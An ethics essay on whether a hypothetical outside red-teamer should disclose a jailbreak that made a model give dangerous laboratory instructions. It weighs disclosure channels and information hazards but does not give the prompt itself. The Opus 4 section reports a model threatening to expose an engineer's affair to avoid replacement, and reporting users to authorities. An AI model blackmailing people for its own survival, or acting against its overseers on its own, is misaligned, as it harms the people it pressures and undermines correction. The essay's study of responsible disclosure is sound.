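Richard De George, an American business ethicist, wrote about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He offered engineers and other workers in large corporations a rule of thumb, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes in full. They may go public about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm
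- they have told their superiors
- their superiors did nothing satisfactory, and they have tried every other channel in the company, including the board

De George thought they had a duty to go public only if they also had documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they were right and the company was wrong, and strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm.

Ines can show that the harm is serious, and she has told her contact at Larkfield, the closest she has to a superior. But she hasn't tried the board. Labenz reached one of OpenAI's directors only because his friends could introduce him, so under a strict reading of De George, many outside testers would have to stay silent because they have no way to reach a director. It seems more sensible to ask her to try every channel she can reach. Even then she would have no duty to go public. She can prove from her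 notes that the flaw exists, but not that Larkfield's plans are wrong, since she doesn't know what they are. She also has little reason to think that a story would stop the launch. OpenAI released o3 on schedule, days after newspapers reported that its tests had been rushed.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) argues that this standard theory doesn't fit the facts. Whistleblowers often make much greater sacrifices than we normally expect people to make to help strangers. Many reveal wrongs that threaten nobody with injury, and many fail to prevent anything. Davis tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. His testimony couldn't save the crew, who were already dead, yet most people think he was right to give it. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis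 misread both the theory and his cases. They could add that honest testimony may prevent the next accident.

Davis bases the duty to disclose on complicity. A voluntary member of a legitimate organisation must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks.

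So what Larkfield does with Ines's work matters a great deal. If it advertises that outside experts red-teamed Heron, her nine days of testing help reassure customers about a model she knows is dangerous. Davis's reasoning would then support a duty to speak even if nobody delayed the launch. If Larkfield never mentions its testers, her work contributes almost nothing to the wrong and the duty mostly disappears, although Heron is just as dangerous. This odd result suggests that complicity can't be the only reason to speak. It's also doubtful that nine days' work made her a member of Larkfield.

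Sissela Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work. She finds that whistleblowing involves dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. As a dissenter, a whistleblower should check her facts and weigh the public benefit against the harm. Because she is breaching a loyalty, she should go outside the organisation only as a last resort. Because she is accusing people, she owes them fairness and should preferably give her name.

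This affects what Ines may say more than whether she may speak. If she says "Larkfield ignored my warning", she accuses the staff of something she hasn't established. "I reported a serious flaw on 10 February, and Larkfield hasn't told me whether it will fix it" is accurate even if a team is already working on the repair. Bok would probably want her to ask once more and give Larkfield a deadline to answer.

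The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018) that individual dissent can be praiseworthy without being a duty, but that people do have an institutional duty to blow the whistle as part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. Their *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) contrasts whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience with whistleblowing as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself.

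Larkfield brought Ines in to find flaws, so on this view she should keep pressing her report until someone with authority answers it, even if she doesn't feel brave or certain. The view supports going to a newspaper less strongly, at least while other channels might work. It also applies less clearly to a private company than to the government bodies in Ceva and Bocchiola's best-known examples, the cases of Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning.

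Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power*, objects that the account relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) makes almost the opposite complaint about Ceva's later work with Ferretti, arguing that disclosure should stay a last resort and not become common practice. Both objections have more force against leaks than against internal reports, which a company can receive every week without much damage to anybody.

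Under all four accounts, Ines should write to someone more senior at Larkfield today. They differ about what she should do if nobody has answered by 1 March. De George would then permit a newspaper story but not require one, while Davis might require one, depending on Larkfield's advertising. Bok would permit a carefully worded story. Ceva and Bocchiola would more naturally send her to an authority that can make Larkfield answer.

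Ruth, Larkfield's own biological-risk assessor, is closer to having a duty. She has seen the memo, so she has the documents De George asks for, and her assessments contribute directly to the launch.

### Does an outside tester owe less loyalty?

Ruth has had years of salary and training, and has colleagues who might suffer if the launch failed, while Ines had only nine days and a contact address. If whistleblowing means sounding an alarm from within, as Bok says, Ines has much less loyalty to breach. The philosopher Ronald Duska went further and argued that a company isn't a proper object of loyalty at all, because it exists to make money and won't sacrifice itself for its staff. Oxford University Press treats this as an open question in its study guide to a textbook chapter on whistleblowing. Duska's conclusion seems right, at least for outside testers. Customers trust an outsider's test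 because they expect her not to take the company's side, so loyalty to the company would make her worse at the job.

But Ines also made a promise, and she can't excuse breaking it by saying that she never belonged to the company and so owes it no loyalty. Larkfield let her use Heron because she signed. If anything, she signed more freely than Ruth did, since it's easier to turn down nine days of testing than a job.

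In both cases, the promise is weaker where it affects people who never agreed to it. Larkfield and Ines can agree to keep the launch date secret, because few others have a claim to know it. But a contract between them can't cancel what each owes to a stranger who might die because of Heron's instructions. Ines also can't easily say that Larkfield's failures are none of her business. Ceva and Dorota Mokrosinska argued in 2020 that every member of a well-ordered society has a general duty of answerability when institutions fail.

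The main practical difference is that Ruth can find out whether anyone is repairing Heron, while Ines can only ask. So although Ines owes Larkfield less loyalty than Ruth does, she should be slower to accuse it.

### Information hazards

A disclosure can teach people how to do harm. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "information hazard", distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the text of Ines's prompt or the instructions that Heron wrote. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from publicity that alerts people to something worth trying.

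Leaving out the prompt removes the data hazard but not the other two. In Heron's case they are small, since attackers already know about role-play prompts and try them on every new model. But suppose Ines had found that Heron could design a poison from a cheap household product that nobody regards as dangerous. Even a vague mention of "a new poison from an ordinary cleaning product" would prompt people to look for it. She should then give the finding only to people who can act on it, and tell the public at most that she has reported a serious chemical risk. She can test a public statement by asking whether a competent stranger could do more harm after reading it.

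### Fewer testers, thinner records

Companies may respond to leaks by inviting fewer testers and writing less down. Suppose Larkfield invites 20 testers a year, and they find ten serious flaws. After a leak, it invites only five, and they find four flaws. The leak would have to do a lot of good to make up for the six serious flaws a year that nobody finds before launch.

This decision would hurt Larkfield too, because its customers would find the flaws that testers could have caught. If testers go public only when a company has failed to answer a serious report, Larkfield can prevent most leaks with little effort by answering such reports. A tester who posts alarming outputs without warning gives the company no chance to respond first, so she does more to discourage it from inviting testers again.

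There is little direct evidence of how leaks affect testing, but people had a closely related argument in May 2025, just after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, Anthropic's staff placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to reveal the affair. In another test, it reported "unethical" conduct to the authorities.

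In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported that headlines responded by announcing that the model "will scheme", while people on social media complained about its "ratting" and said the results made them distrust Anthropic. Goldman praised the company's openness but feared that its rivals would disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Before the launch, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber had told her that the company hoped instead for a "race to the top" in which its example would put pressure on others.

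Her examples don't show that the backlash silenced anyone. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but that was in March and April, before Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic's candid risk report of August 2026 shows that it wasn't deterred either. This is mildly reassuring, though we can't count the reports that companies decided not to write because they feared a backlash.

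Goldman also quoted Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who argued that such information is mainly for the minority of people who track AI closely to keep it from causing major harm. This is a good reason to publish, but neither a company nor a tester can choose who reads the published information. Goldman wanted openness with context, and thought nobody had yet worked out how to provide both.

The missing context in the blackmail test was that Anthropic had built the scenario to force the model to choose between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone. The result is worrying even with that context, but without it, readers may expect Claude to threaten them during ordinary work. Ines should likewise explain that Heron's 9 failures in 20 attempts came from a prompt an expert wrote to defeat its safeguards. Otherwise, readers may think Heron gives dangerous answers to nearly half of ordinary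 questions.

### Partial evidence and mixed motives

Testers rarely see enough to judge a company's whole safety effort. Labenz later decided that OpenAI's was more serious than he had believed. The risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of testers, because any one of them can disclose alone. If each of four testers has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a disclosure is justified, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

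So if Ines learns that the other three experts saw the same result and kept quiet, she should ask herself what she has missed. But if they were afraid of losing work, their silence is weak evidence that she has missed something, and fear of retaliation is common among people who discover wrongdoing.

Larkfield can also correct her mistakes. Her NDA already covers anything it tells her, so it could show her the repair plan at little risk. If it refuses, it has little ground to complain if she relies on the evidence she has. Her partial evidence may be enough for a regulator, which can demand the rest, even when it isn't enough for a newspaper.

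She might also be helping a rival, pursuing a grievance or seeking publicity. John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified against President Nixon, argued in a column on OpEdNews that a leaker's motives help us judge whether a leak is true, and that WikiLeaks ignored them. He has a point, but "9 of 20" can be checked against Larkfield's logs whether or not Ines likes the company. If she says that its staff don't care about safety, readers can rely only on her judgement, and they would want to know that a competitor pays her as a consultant.

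A person's motives can also make an accurate disclosure misleading by affecting what they leave out. A consultant who works for a competitor might report Larkfield's failures accurately but omit identical failures at the competitor. Ines should therefore declare any connection to a competitor, and a journalist should ask how other models perform on the same test.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a long-standing compromise between silence and publication. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time to fix it, and then publishes. In June 2024, AI policy researchers proposed a similar process for "dual-use capabilities". These are abilities of an AI model that may help defenders but could also seriously threaten public safety or security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build.

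Under the proposal, anyone who found such a capability would report it to a coordinator within the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies, AI companies and others who could do something about the danger, giving them as much time as possible to prepare before the public heard. The main difference from disclosing software flaws is the extra recipients, since a software maker can usually repair a flaw alone. In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a developer discovers before launch that its model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

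Ines's result would clearly qualify. The "fix after launch" memo probably wouldn't, because it is about what a company did, not what a model can do. The process would be more useful for preparing society for a danger than for exposing misconduct, and its designers meant it as a minimum, without ruling out other ways to share information.

It also needs a clear definition of what to report. Many of the experts the researchers interviewed considered the existing definitions too vague. Under a vague definition, a cautious company might report everything and swamp the coordinator, or report very little because it wasn't sure the law would protect it.

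*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would reduce it, and 66% to 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would. But only about six of the experts worked in industry, and the results assume that the law requires the measures and competent regulators oversee them.

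Governments have so far built parts of such a system. The 2024 proposal called for strengthening a federal reporting duty created by an executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California now receives incident reports from frontier developers, the EU's AI Office takes reports from insiders, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before launch. None of these bodies appears to do the coordinator's whole job. If Ines reported Heron to the AI Office, for example, it is unclear whether anyone would have to warn the companies that make DNA to order so that they could watch for suspicious purchases.

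### From an internal report to a public summary

For now, a tester has to decide for herself whom to tell and in what order. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) outlines an order for AI agents that report on the companies that made them, starting with internal compliance, then an independent auditor, then a regulator. The same order makes sense for people, although a tester may eventually need to tell the public as well. As the audience grows, she should reveal less about how to exploit the flaw.

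| Recipient | What Ines should include | What she should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's testing team | The prompt, Heron's answers, the version tested and the number of attempts | Guesses about anyone's motives |
| A senior safety manager or the board | The failure rate, why it is dangerous, her earlier reports and the date by which she needs an answer | The prompt, which the testing team already has |
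| An authority that can act | The same facts, with her correspondence and an offer to supply the prompt securely | Design secrets and anything unrelated to the flaw |
| The public | The flaw's existence and seriousness, the test conditions, the dates and Larkfield's response | The prompt, the technique, Heron's answers and the names of junior staff |

Software researchers often allow 90 days for a repair, but Ines had three weeks. She should have worked backwards from 3 March, perhaps giving the testing team one week and senior managers another, so that an authority still had time to ask questions. If all of them failed to act, she could publish something like this:

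> In February I tested an early version of Larkfield's Heron for nine days. In 9 of 20 attempts, a prompt I wrote to defeat its safeguards produced laboratory instructions that I, as a virologist, consider dangerous. I reported this on 10 February. Larkfield has not told me whether it will fix the flaw before the launch on 3 March. I have not tested the version it plans to release.

She would still break her promise, and the law in California would give her little protection. But an attacker would learn very little from the statement, and Larkfield could answer it in one sentence if it had already fixed the flaw. A hospital that was about to buy Heron would know what to ask. If she instead posted the prompt, or wrote only that Heron was "a bioweapon in a box", she would break the same promise with much less to justify it.

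### When to skip a step

Waiting for a recipient to respond makes sense only if they can act before the harm begins. On 24 February, with a week left, Ines should write to Larkfield's board and to an authority on the same day instead of trying them in turn. An emergency usually shortens the wait, but it seldom justifies leaving the company out, because only Larkfield can switch Heron off at once. If Heron were already helping somebody plan an attack, she should call Larkfield and the police before calling a reporter. She should tell the public first only if people could use the information to protect themselves and would otherwise get it too late.

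Reporting internally can backfire if the people who receive reports are part of the problem. *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* (Hersh, 2023) repeats Bok's warning that companies' open-door policies can turn into traps if those in charge planned the abuse. A report would then tell them who knows and give them time to destroy the evidence.

A general distrust of management isn't enough to justify skipping a channel, since almost anyone with a grievance could claim it. Ruth has a specific reason to avoid the manager who wrote "fix after launch", but not the board, which may never have heard of the flaw. If she found minutes showing that the board had approved the delay, she could go straight to an authority, but she still wouldn't have a reason to go straight to the press. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise let an urgent report bypass internal compliance, but only to reach an auditor or a regulator.

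The prompt is no safer to publish when the matter is urgent or a manager is corrupt, because it endangers people who had no part in Larkfield's failings. If Ruth suspects that the same prompt works on other companies' models, she has a better reason to share it privately with their security teams, who need the exact wording to test and repair their safeguards.
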